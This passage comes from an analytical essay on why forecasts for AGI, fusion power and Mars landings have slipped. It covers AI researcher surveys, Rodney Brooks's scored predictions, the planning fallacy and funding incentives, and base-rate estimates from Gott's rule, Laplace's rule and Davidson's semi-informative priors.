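| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | −0.2 | 2164 | 4.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | −13 | 2116 | −48 |

The 2016 figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gave combined forecasts of 45 years and, for full automation, about 120 years. The median answer for full automation was 100 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the later figures, except the 2022 date of 2060, which VentureBeat reported.

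Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, a slippage rate of −2. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 24. By contrast, most of the slippage rates for fusion and Mars were well above zero.

Almost all of the change in researchers' expected date came in a single year. The date had shifted by only about one year between 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts. A separate survey in late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found a 50% chance by 2060 of machines that can do "every or almost every task" that people can. OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the next autumn the expected date was 13 years earlier. The organisers had also started to survey authors from six conferences and journals instead of two, so a different mix of researchers may explain some of the change.

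Extending a trend like this would be a mistake, because the result depends heavily on the rate chosen. If the forecast date kept moving two years earlier each year (a rate of −2), high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2031. The rate from 2016 to 2022 gives about 2055, and the rate from 2022 to 2023 gives late 2024, which has already passed. A forecast date can also move much closer when the event is not near, as von Braun's date for Mars did.

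The wording of the question changes the answer even more than the year of the survey does. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations are made of tasks. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2023 put the automation of every occupation 69 years after the arrival of such a machine. They can't have had a precise model of how automation would happen. Their dates are better read as a sign of growing optimism than as estimates of when human-level AI will arrive.

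AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics have already failed. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize) in about 2050. In a further survey in December 2024, the median was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved two of the seven, Navier-Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, in the autumn of 2026. A 50% chance by 2054 is compatible with a small chance by 2026, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the researchers' forecasts. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

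AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the full 2024 survey, describes advanced AI as coming "sooner than we thought". Researchers' forecasts for general capabilities thus continued to move earlier, but their forecasts for one of the most important mathematical milestones had moved in the wrong direction.

More recent forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October 2026, predicts simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to score it fairly. The report rated two of its ten predictions from the previous year as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. The expert panel in the spring of 2026 did define AGI, as AI that beats a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks for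 at most five times the human cost, and its median date was 2050.

The *AI 2027* team forecasts a narrower event, the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. By November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused some 80% of the speed-up. Company leaders' dates have usually been too early, but these forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and until recently expected a later date. Their new forecast deserves more weight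 than a prediction of "AGI 2027" that doesn't define AGI.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Few people have made forecasts about cars, AI and spaceflight together and later checked them. Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976 and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, published dated predictions on all three on January 1, 2018. He has scored them every New Year since and plans to continue until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Most of the predictions give a year before which an event will not happen, and a few give a year by which it will. He marks others as not happening in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

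| Prediction | Date | Position in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, from 2023 |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is aiming for ten |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task |
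| A driverless taxi that goes anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later | No earlier than 2026 | Has not happened |
| People on Mars use that cargo | No earlier than 2032 | Open |
| A "permanent" colony on Mars | No earlier than 2036 | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer he scored seven more early, with dates up to 2028, because he could no longer see how the events could happen before those dates. He counted all of them as safe except his forecast that suborbital tourist flights would run more than once a week by 2026.

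Brooks's method favours a sceptic, because a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" is right whether the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars also includes a latest date. Brooks was right that the executives were far too optimistic, and he said so when that view was unpopular. But most of his predictions can't show whether he knew when the technology would arrive.

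Brooks's prediction about driverless taxis is the one he may have got wrong. In his January 2025 notes, he wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted, eight years earlier than he expected. He doesn't count it, because people remotely tell the cars what to do when they get stuck. He also finds that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

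Critics can fairly object that Brooks changes the definition of driverless. He replies that the companies changed it, because in 2018 everyone understood "self-driving" to mean that no human would need to intervene. The San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, is good evidence that human help matters. Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day and often sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo doesn't say how often its cars request help in normal conditions.

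In 2026, Brooks himself relaxed the rule for his forecast about 50 cities by deciding that services like Waymo's would count. This made the forecast easier to fail, but it still held comfortably. He has not applied the relaxed rule to his forecast for 2032. If he did, that forecast would probably be wrong by about eight years, unless his complaint about pick-up points is enough to keep it from failing. Remote staff advise Waymo's cars without steering them, and one person can serve many cars. I would count the 2032 forecast as a miss because the cars are driverless in the way that matters most to passengers and taxi drivers.

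Brooks admits that his prediction about language models was lucky. He predicted that the next big thing after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key paper. That paper had appeared in June 2017, but he had no idea that it would lead to language models. He remains wary of them because they produce text that sounds like an answer but may contain invented details. He expects progress to come from "boxing in" the models with other software that checks and limits them, and he thinks more training won't necessarily help.

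This fits some of what happened in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is trustworthy, however often the model makes things up, because a separate program checked every line. But the model still had to find the proof. In January, Brooks had described coding assistants as real progress in a "narrow use field". Models have since solved famous open problems, which makes "narrow" seem too dismissive.

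Brooks is sceptical by temperament, and his Mars dates were years later than the ones Musk was then giving. He now calls his own dates "wildly optimistic" and thinks he "got sucked into the hype". But he underestimated the growth of another SpaceX rocket, the Falcon 9, which had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later.

### Which forecasts were too early, and which too late?

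Most forecasts of when machines would work unaided on public roads or take over a whole profession have given dates that were too early. Most forecasts of models' test scores, or of whether models would solve hard mathematical problems, have been too cautious. SWE-bench Verified is a small exception. Most forecasters expected little effect on jobs and economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that large effects have not appeared.

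Who made the forecasts could explain some of this. Executives selling cars made many of the early promises, while outsiders with nothing to sell made most of the cautious forecasts. But the subject seems to matter too. Amodei and Musk both run companies that sell what they were forecasting. Amodei's forecast about software that his own staff would use was about a year too early, while Musk's forecast about taxis that had to share the road with other traffic was at least five years too early. The 421 people in the AI Digest survey, who made all their predictions at about the same time, were close on several test scores but expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was.

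Customers have paid much more for AI than even bullish forecasters expected. They have to find a product useful before they pay for it, so the record of forecasts doesn't divide simply between the laboratory and the outside world. But revenue can grow quickly without eliminating any occupation, as programmers and office workers pay for tools that do part of their work. Sales can therefore exceed forecasts even when AI replaces fewer people than predicted.

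Most of these forecasts were for dates no more than five years away. The researchers' date of 2047 and the expert panel's date of 2050 are still more than twenty years away, and neither the missed robotaxi dates nor the FrontierMath scores can prove whether those two forecasts are too early or too late.

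## Why did the dates slip, and do the same causes act on AI?

The dates for thinking machines, fusion power and Mars landings slipped for different reasons, only some of which apply to AI in 2026. AI companies can test new models within months and sell them long before reaching AGI, whereas a fusion company has no electricity to sell until its plant works. But AI companies still gain from naming early dates, people still disagree about what AGI is, and machines that do physical work are spreading slowly.

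### Mistaking a first success for steady progress

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, blames overconfident AI forecasts on four fallacies. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised AI in 1965, described one of them, the "first-step fallacy". This is the assumption that AI research has followed a single path towards intelligence since the first programs, so that every improvement brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that a monkey climbing a tree is on its way to the Moon.

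Early AI is the clearest example, since Simon based his sweeping predictions on a handful of programs. Even Claude Shannon, who was cautious on other occasions, said in 1961 that he expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

Success in one field can also raise hopes in another. In *We're putting together a list of big, high profile goals*, Gelman quotes the writer Mark Palko on why people around 1970 expected so much. Engineers had needed only about a decade to get from the atomic bomb to a reactor that could power a submarine, so a fusion reactor seemed within reach. Palko thinks people believed they were at the start or middle of a long period of progress when they were near its end. Gelman doubts that Mars belongs on the list, because plenty of people were sceptical about it at the time.

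Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps include Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 now looks like a real step, since AI companies have built far more capable models by enlarging and refining the same kind of system. Those models prove theorems, write software and complete some freelance projects to a professional standard. Enlarging and refining them further may not lead to AGI, but their progress covers too many tasks to dismiss as one narrow success.

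Another of Mitchell's fallacies is to assume that whatever is easy for people is easy for machines. The reverse is often true, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that evolution had refined our perception and movement for so long that we no longer notice how difficult they are. This fallacy still matters in 2026. In the summer, Brooks wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot able to get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He thinks videos of humanoid robots mislead people because companies film them on sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody else around. He also expects robot hands to remain far worse than human ones beyond 2036. Brooks sells a different kind of robot, but he co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows the problem well. However, Mitchell also counted conversation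 among the hardest things for machines, and language models now converse fluently.

Mitchell also warns about "wishful mnemonics", a term that Drew McDermott coined in 1976. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Researchers also give tests hopeful names. Programs had beaten people on tests of "reading comprehension" by 2021, but some did so by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. A checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because the proof is itself the goal. A programming test only stands in for a programmer's job, so a high score is weaker evidence that a model can do that job.

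The remaining fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. She doubts that anyone can reach human-level AI by matching the brain's computing power, because human thought seems to depend on a body and emotions. This argument has held up least well, because models without bodies have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than a century. It may still apply to common sense or physical skill.

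Brooks made a similar list in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017). His seven "sins" are:

1. Overestimating a technology's effects in the short run and underestimating them in the long run.
2. Treating a future technology as magic, with no limits.
3. Seeing a machine perform one task and assuming it has the wider competence of a person who can do that task.
4. Using "suitcase words" such as "learning", which carry many meanings.
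5. Expecting exponential growth to continue.
6. Imagining a new technology in a world that is otherwise unchanged, as Hollywood films do.
7. Underestimating how long deployment takes.

Wladawsky-Berger considered four of these especially relevant to the AI hype of January 2025, including confusing performance with competence. As an example, Brooks wrote that a program able to label a photo "people playing Frisbee in the park" had no chance of saying whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's models can answer that easily, but they still do much better on tests than on whole freelance projects, so the warning remains useful.

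Brooks used the iPod to show how exponential growth can end. The storage that $400 bought grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had kept doubling every year, a $400 iPod would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth stopped because the devices could already hold all the music and videos that most people wanted. In fusion, growth continued, but researchers had underestimated how much was needed.

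Recent AI forecasters have more often erred by doubting that a trend would continue. Brooks called the success of deep learning "an isolated event", but language models followed within a few years. Todd's forecasts were too low partly because he expected a slowdown that didn't happen. Measured trends in test scores and in the length of tasks AI can finish are therefore good evidence about the next year or two, but much weaker evidence about skills that nobody is measuring.

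### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) described the planning fallacy, the tendency of planners to think through the steps of their own project and ignore how long similar projects took. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. If there are twenty such conditions, each independent and 95% likely to be met, the chance of meeting all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This is unintuitive because each problem is unlikely on its own. When planners add time for delays, they usually add too little because they start from the planned date.

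In the best-known experiment, reported in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5, not counting four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third met their own best estimate, and fewer than half met the date they had given for the case in which everything went as badly as it possibly could.

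In other experiments, Buehler and colleagues found that people blamed earlier delays on unusual events that seemed unlikely to recur. People who were told to connect their past experience with the new prediction did not underestimate how long they would take. Those who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated it.

The fusion project ITER is a much larger example. Its managers had a detailed schedule, but the date for full operation still slipped by twelve years. Some of Musk's Mars dates also assumed that almost nothing would go wrong.

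In Todd's review, the leaders of AI companies were slightly too early and outsiders were too cautious. The thesis experiments found the same pattern, but the resemblance may be a coincidence, because a student knows what remains to be written while nobody has a list of the steps to superintelligence. Predicting the date of superintelligence is less like predicting when a thesis will be finished than predicting when leukaemia will be cured, which Kahneman and Tversky gave as an example of a forecast with few useful precedents. The planning fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt a data centre's opening date, but it only weakly explains errors in AGI forecasts.

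### Rewards for naming an early date

People who need money or support for a technology have a reason to say it will arrive soon. Sociologists call the study of such promises the sociology of expectations. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that people use claims about the future to gather resources and coordinate their work. They note that people feel pressure to exaggerate a field's promise, but also to tone it down once the claims start to damage reputations and investment. Brown, in *Hope Against Hype*, writes that talking up biotechnology brings in money from funding agencies and investors.

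Fusion officials had to offer Congress dates to get money, and private fusion companies now make similar promises to investors. AI companies have an even stronger incentive to promise dates, because they need hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and data centres.

It's harder to show how much the incentive changes the dates. Brown and Michael used documents, interviews and focus groups to study animal-to-human organ transplants, and did not compare forecasters who stood to gain with those who didn't. Todd's results suggest that the effect on recent short-term AI forecasts was small, since the company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of superforecasters with nothing to sell.

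Frightening forecasts can attract attention too. Audétat (2022) asks in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media. People may gain an audience or donations by warning that superintelligence is near or by calling it all hype. A financial or professional motive is a good reason to check a forecast, but it doesn't show which way the forecast is wrong.

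### Support that ends before the work does

Crewed Mars missions are the clearest example of dates slipping for lack of steady funding. NASA's plans needed it for a decade or more, but presidents and Congress kept choosing other priorities. The American fusion plan of 1976 failed partly for the same reason.

Even useful technologies can come close to cancellation. The United States began launching satellites for GPS, its navigation system, in 1978 and nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s. The military first used it in combat in 1991. If the government had cancelled GPS in 1985, people might now remember it as another overpromised technology. Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, says one of his own research contributions took thirty years to start becoming practical, and argues that research therefore needs steady funding.

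AI has not lost its support so far. Much of the money comes from large companies with profitable businesses, so no single government can end the work by cutting a budget. Investors could still withdraw, and companies or governments could decide to slow development because they consider it dangerous. Current spending is good evidence that a lack of money isn't delaying AI now, but weak evidence about whether it will in 2030.

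### Slow and costly trials

Engineers learn from mistakes faster when they can try again soon. ITER will begin research 28 years after its construction agreement if the current schedule holds, and Mars launch windows allow only four or five attempts in a decade.

AI developers can train and test a new model within months. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes this as the "gold rush" that begins once an idea works in the laboratory, with major improvements about every six months, or about twenty in a decade. Forecasters' mistakes also become apparent sooner, as the spring 2026 survey about the length of AI tasks showed.

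Fast trials are the clearest difference between AI and the other two technologies, but they don't guarantee success. AI researchers in the 1960s could also rewrite a program and run it again, though computers were scarce, and they still missed their dates by decades. The methods they were testing couldn't do what they wanted. Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to mature, and some take much longer. Researchers published the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, but neural networks became the main method for image recognition only after 2012. If superintelligence needs another idea of that kind, rapid testing of today's models may not produce it. But AI might shorten the search, since it already does some of the research at AI companies.

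Some AI trials are slow. A driverless car fault that appears once in a million miles will stay hidden until the cars have driven about that far. Robots can also break things or injure people while they learn.

### No usable product before the final goal

Fusion companies can sell some magnets and other parts, but they can't sell power from a reactor that consumes more than it produces. So they depend on people willing to pay for a distant goal. NASA's Mars plans had the same weakness. SpaceX avoided it by using revenue from satellite launches to develop better rockets.

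The AI researchers of the 1960s had almost nothing to sell either. Today's AI companies have customers who pay for models that fall well short of AGI, so they can keep going even if AGI takes longer than they expect. Their revenue doesn't yet cover the industry's spending.

A profitable product can also divert a company from its original goal. SpaceX must now divide its money among Mars, satellites and data centres. An AI company could similarly turn from superintelligence research to cheaper, more reliable office software if that pays better. This hasn't obviously happened, partly because the research that makes models more capable also makes them easier to sell.

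### A goal that is undefined or changes

Fusion power and crewed Mars missions have fairly clear tests of success, though Helion replaced the goal for its prototype with an easier one. AGI has no agreed test, which is one reason forecasts of it differ by decades.

Brooks's warning about magic applies to superintelligence. In his MIT Technology Review essay, he imagines showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton couldn't explain how it worked, so he wouldn't know that it needed recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. People who discuss a machine far beyond present technology are in a similar position and can credit it with any power they like. This makes their claims hard to test, but it doesn't show that such a machine is far away.

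A goal can also appear to recede because people learn more about it. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, written around 2023, gives the example of driverless cars. Engineers first had to keep a car in its lane. Once the cars were driving millions of miles, they encountered fire hoses, wet concrete and people who put traffic cones on their bonnets to confuse them. Each success exposed problems that the engineers could not have encountered before, so the remaining work seemed to grow as they advanced.

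Second Thoughts expected the same for AGI, which it thought was decades away. At the time, models mostly handled short tasks that a new employee could do in the first five minutes on the job. That obstacle has shrunk considerably, because AI can now reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person hours. Other parts of human work may still be hidden, as the many failed freelance projects suggest.

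In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks tried to get around the lack of a definition. He reasoned that human-level AI should be able to drive a car, so it can't arrive before fully driverless cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, expected those cars to join the roads over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks concluded that AGI must be at least that far away.

Brooks's argument works only if AGI includes driving. Many current definitions leave out physical tasks, and AI has already produced major mathematical proofs though it can't yet drive everywhere. Brooks also treated a forecast of when self-driving cars would be widespread as a forecast of when they would work. A reader pointed out that Urmson expected small-scale services within five years, which would then spread gradually over 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson meant cars able to go anywhere, but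 Brooks has since warned against confusing the two kinds of date.

### Deployment that lags behind capability

A technology can work for years before many people use it. In 1987 Brooks attended a talk about a car that had driven itself on a motorway near Munich. Almost forty years later, Waymo is licensed to operate about 4,000 cars in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's traffic. Brooks thinks that software usually takes at least twenty years to spread widely, and that technologies which reshaped the economy took more than fifty.

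Equipment lasts a long time, and its owners rarely replace it just because something better exists. Brooks has seen factories still using computers with Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. Even a very successful hardware business grows more slowly than software can. Brooks calculates that the total number of Falcon 9 launches grew 38% a year for eight years, which he considers very fast for such a complex technology. Revenue at the leading AI companies has grown far faster.

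Language models have spread much faster than Brooks's rule for software would suggest, because customers already had computers and internet connections. But buying a tool is easier than reorganising work around it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and these steps can become the bottleneck once code is quick to write.

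In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quoted in January 2025, Brooks wrote that we were not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job or replacing scientists with AI programs. Both statements still hold, despite AI's recent results in programming and mathematics. But readers who took him to mean that AI would do little important science would have been badly surprised.

Slow deployment mainly delays a technology's effects on the economy. It may not delay superintelligence, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Brooks expects people to have plenty of warning, since weaker machines will arrive first and the world will adjust to them. That would be less reassuring if the machines improved much faster than people could adjust.

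### What Apollo and the Manhattan Project had

In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed landing a person on the Moon and returning them safely before the end of the decade. Two astronauts landed on July 20, 1969. Kennedy had strong political reasons to name an ambitious date, so such reasons alone do not mean a forecast will fail.

Apollo had a clear goal and a fixed deadline. At its peak in 1966, NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. It could also test things quickly, because the Moon is three days away and suitable launch dates come up every month. In 1965 and 1966, NASA flew ten crewed Gemini missions to practise manoeuvres such as docking. When a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA had enough time and money to redesign the capsule and still meet the deadline. Apollo had no product to sell along the way, but it didn't need one while the government kept paying. Congress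 was already cutting NASA's budget before the first landing, and NASA later cancelled the last three landings.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also had a clear goal and ample money. Its scientists showed early on, with the Chicago reactor of 1942, that a chain reaction would sustain itself. They pursued several ways of making bomb material at once. When they found in 1944 that their simplest design wouldn't work with plutonium, they were already developing another. They tested a bomb in July 1945. Even this project missed an early date. British scientists had estimated in 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

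Both projects needed only a few working examples, so they didn't have to wait for millions of people to adopt anything. People also cite them because they succeeded. According to Gelman's page, the US National Institutes of Health began an artificial heart programme in 1964 with a clear goal, public money and an end-of-decade deadline, which it missed. Money and a clear goal help, but they can't make up for a problem that is much harder than anyone realised.

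AI has funding on a similar scale to both projects, and its trials are faster. Unlike them, it has no agreed goal, and nobody has shown that present methods lead to superintelligence, whereas the 1942 experiment showed that a chain reaction was possible.

### The causes side by side

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above and in the histories of each field.

| Cause | Early AI | Fusion | Mars | AI in 2026 |
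| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First success mistaken for steady progress | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: progress covers many mental tasks, but robots lag |
| Planning fallacy | Weak: few detailed plans | Strong, especially at ITER | Moderate | Weak to moderate: company leaders are slightly early; little evidence for AGI |
| Rewards for early dates | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong incentive; weak evidence of how much it changes the dates |
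| Support that ends early | Moderate: strong in Britain, disputed in the United States | Strong in the United States | Strong | Absent so far; weak evidence about later years |
| Slow and costly trials | Weak to moderate: computers were scarce | Strong | Strong | Weak for software, strong for cars and robots |
| No product before the goal | Strong until about 1980 | Strong | Strong for NASA, weaker for SpaceX | Absent: customers already pay for today's models |
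| Undefined or changing goal | Strong | Weak, with exceptions such as Helion | Weak for a landing, stronger for a city | Strong |
| Slow deployment | Moderate: expert systems were costly to maintain | Untested | Does not affect a first landing | Strong for physical work; mixed for software, where code has grown much faster than releases |

A single cause can be enough to stop a project, so counting the strong entries in each column would be misleading. If present methods can't produce superintelligence, fast trials and paying customers won't make the current forecasts come true, though they should help researchers discover the methods' limits sooner. An undefined goal and slow adoption by customers may do little to delay superintelligence if the methods can produce it.

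## How much should past failures lower the odds of a new forecast?

If people have tried to achieve something for seventy years without success, and we know nothing else about it, a standard rule of probability gives them about a 12% chance of succeeding in the next ten. The figure is nearly the same for AGI, a fusion plant and a crewed landing on Mars, so we can't use it to tell which of them is close. A record of missed dates is a good reason to give the next date less weight, but not to think the event less likely than if nobody had forecast it.

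### When the wait matches the age of the programme

Turchi, who has been around fusion research for sixty years, recalls hearing people promise a reactor within 10 years when the research was 10 years old, and within 20 years when it was 20 years old. By 2022 he thought a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away. He calls this a problem in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time".

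Turchi's pattern exaggerates how much actual forecasts slipped. If the wait grows by a year every year, the expected date moves two years later every year, which is a slippage rate of 2. The rates measured for fusion were all below 1. But if you distrust the forecasters and know only how long people have been trying, the pattern is close to a rule that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

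Gott's rule assumes that you come across something at a random moment in its existence. There is then a one in four chance that you are in the first quarter of its life, in which case it will last more than three times as long again as it has lasted so far. In general, the chance that the remaining time is more than k times the elapsed time is:

1 ÷ (1 + k)

Crooked Timber's *Against the Copernicans* (2007) discusses the simplest case, in which k is 1 and the chance is one half. Counting from the start of the American research programme in 1951, people have wanted fusion power without having it for about 75 years, so the rule gives even odds that they will wait at least another 75. Turchi's pattern is therefore the median estimate from Gott's rule.

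The range around that estimate is very wide. In a *New Scientist* article, Gott puts 95% confidence on the future lasting between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For fusion, that means a wait of about two years to 2,925 years.

Gott, in *Space Longevity*, tested the 95% version on the 313 world leaders in power on May 27, 1993, and found that it succeeded for 94.55% of them, with one case still open. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the predicted ranges are so wide. For a leader who had been in office for two years, the prediction would be correct if they left between 19 days and 78 years later.

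In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves rejects the reasoning behind this rule. The rule can be right on average across everything you might encounter, but once you know a particular thing's age, you also have to consider how long such things usually last. A 90-year-old woman, for example, doesn't have even odds of reaching 180. The rule is more tempting for fusion than for people because nobody has data on how long technologies usually stay unfinished, but the lack of data doesn't make the rule any sounder.

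The answer also depends on what you time. People have been planning crewed Mars missions for about 74 years and flying in space for 65. The rule therefore gives a middle estimate of 74 more years until a landing, but only 65 more years of human spaceflight. Gott worried that human spaceflight might end too soon, and urged people to set up a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years.

### Laplace's rule

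The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His method also works for something that has not happened in any year so far.

Suppose that each year of effort has the same chance p of success, but nobody knows what p is. Before the first attempt, treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all the possible values of p is:

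∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). If n failures have already happened, the chance that the next m years fail too is the second figure divided by the first, or (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The chance of success within the next m years is therefore:

1 − (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1) = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

For the ten years from the end of 2026, it gives:

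| Goal | Counting from | Years without success | Chance by the end of 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI | 1956, the Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 10 ÷ 81 = 12.3% |
| Fusion power on the grid | 1951, the start of the American programme | 75 | 10 ÷ 86 = 11.6% |
| People on Mars | 1952, von Braun's plan, first published in German | 74 | 10 ÷ 85 = 11.8% |

Gott's rule gives almost the same answers because its formula for the chance of success within m years, m ÷ (n + m), omits only the extra 1.

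All three figures are about 12% because work on all three goals began within five years of one another. The rule would give time travel a similar chance if a few physicists had begun work on it in 1955. Choosing another defensible starting date can also change the odds a lot, even though the technology is the same. If you count AI from 2012, when neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 rises to 40%. If you count Mars from 2002, when Musk founded SpaceX, the chance of a landing rises to 29%.

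To tell the three goals apart, we need to look at the details of each. On Musk's current schedule, a crew is very unlikely to leave for Mars before 2033. Laplace's rule spreads the chance of a landing over all ten years, but a landing is already close to impossible in most of them. A fusion plant could in principle start sooner, though nobody has shown that one can breed its own tritium. AI developers can try a new model within months, and recent models have improved very quickly.

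Turchi points out that people used to say electric rocket propulsion was thirty years away and always would be, but hundreds of spacecraft now use it. He attributes this to frequent tests with a short turnaround, which meant that progress no longer depended only on how long people had been trying. He fears that useful fusion experiments may be too large and expensive to run this way, though smaller designs could help.

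### Davidson's estimate for AGI

Laplace's rule has an absurd starting point. Someone who applied it at the Dartmouth workshop would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to use history to choose a more sensible starting point. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

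His most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of effort. If this is 1 in N, then after n failed years the chance for the next year is 1 in N + n, at the setting he mostly used for how fast to learn from failure. The chance of success within m years is then:

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, Laplace's rule sets N at 2, while Davidson's central choice was 300. At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years and 16 remained until the end of 2036, so the chance of artificial general intelligence by then was 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or about 4%.

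Past failures matter much less with this starting point. Under Laplace's rule, 64 failures cut the chance for the next year from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. With Davidson's starting point, they cut it only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. He compares this to someone who lands in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If they had expected rain every other day, they should now expect it about one day in twelve. If they had expected it one day in fifty, their estimate should barely change, to one day in sixty.

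How much past failures should lower your estimate depends on how hard you thought the task was at the start. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a very low estimate. His own low-end figure of 1% by 2036 comes almost entirely from assuming a first-trial probability of 1 in 1,000. Anyone who assumes this must have expected from the start that AGI would probably take many centuries.

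Davidson's evidence for 1 in 300 is thin, as he says. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. These were all successes, so he allowed for failures by assuming only a 25% chance of success within 100 years, which works out at 1 in 300. He checked this against two other comparisons. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggested a chance below 1 in 130, and the rate at which mathematicians solve famous conjectures was about 1 in 170 each year. He thought the conjectures were the least relevant comparison, though they had the best data.

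It also matters what counts as an attempt. A calendar year counts the same whether ten people or ten thousand are working on AI. Davidson therefore tried two alternatives. One counts each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. The other counts each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036:

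| What counts as an attempt | Low estimate for AGI by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% |

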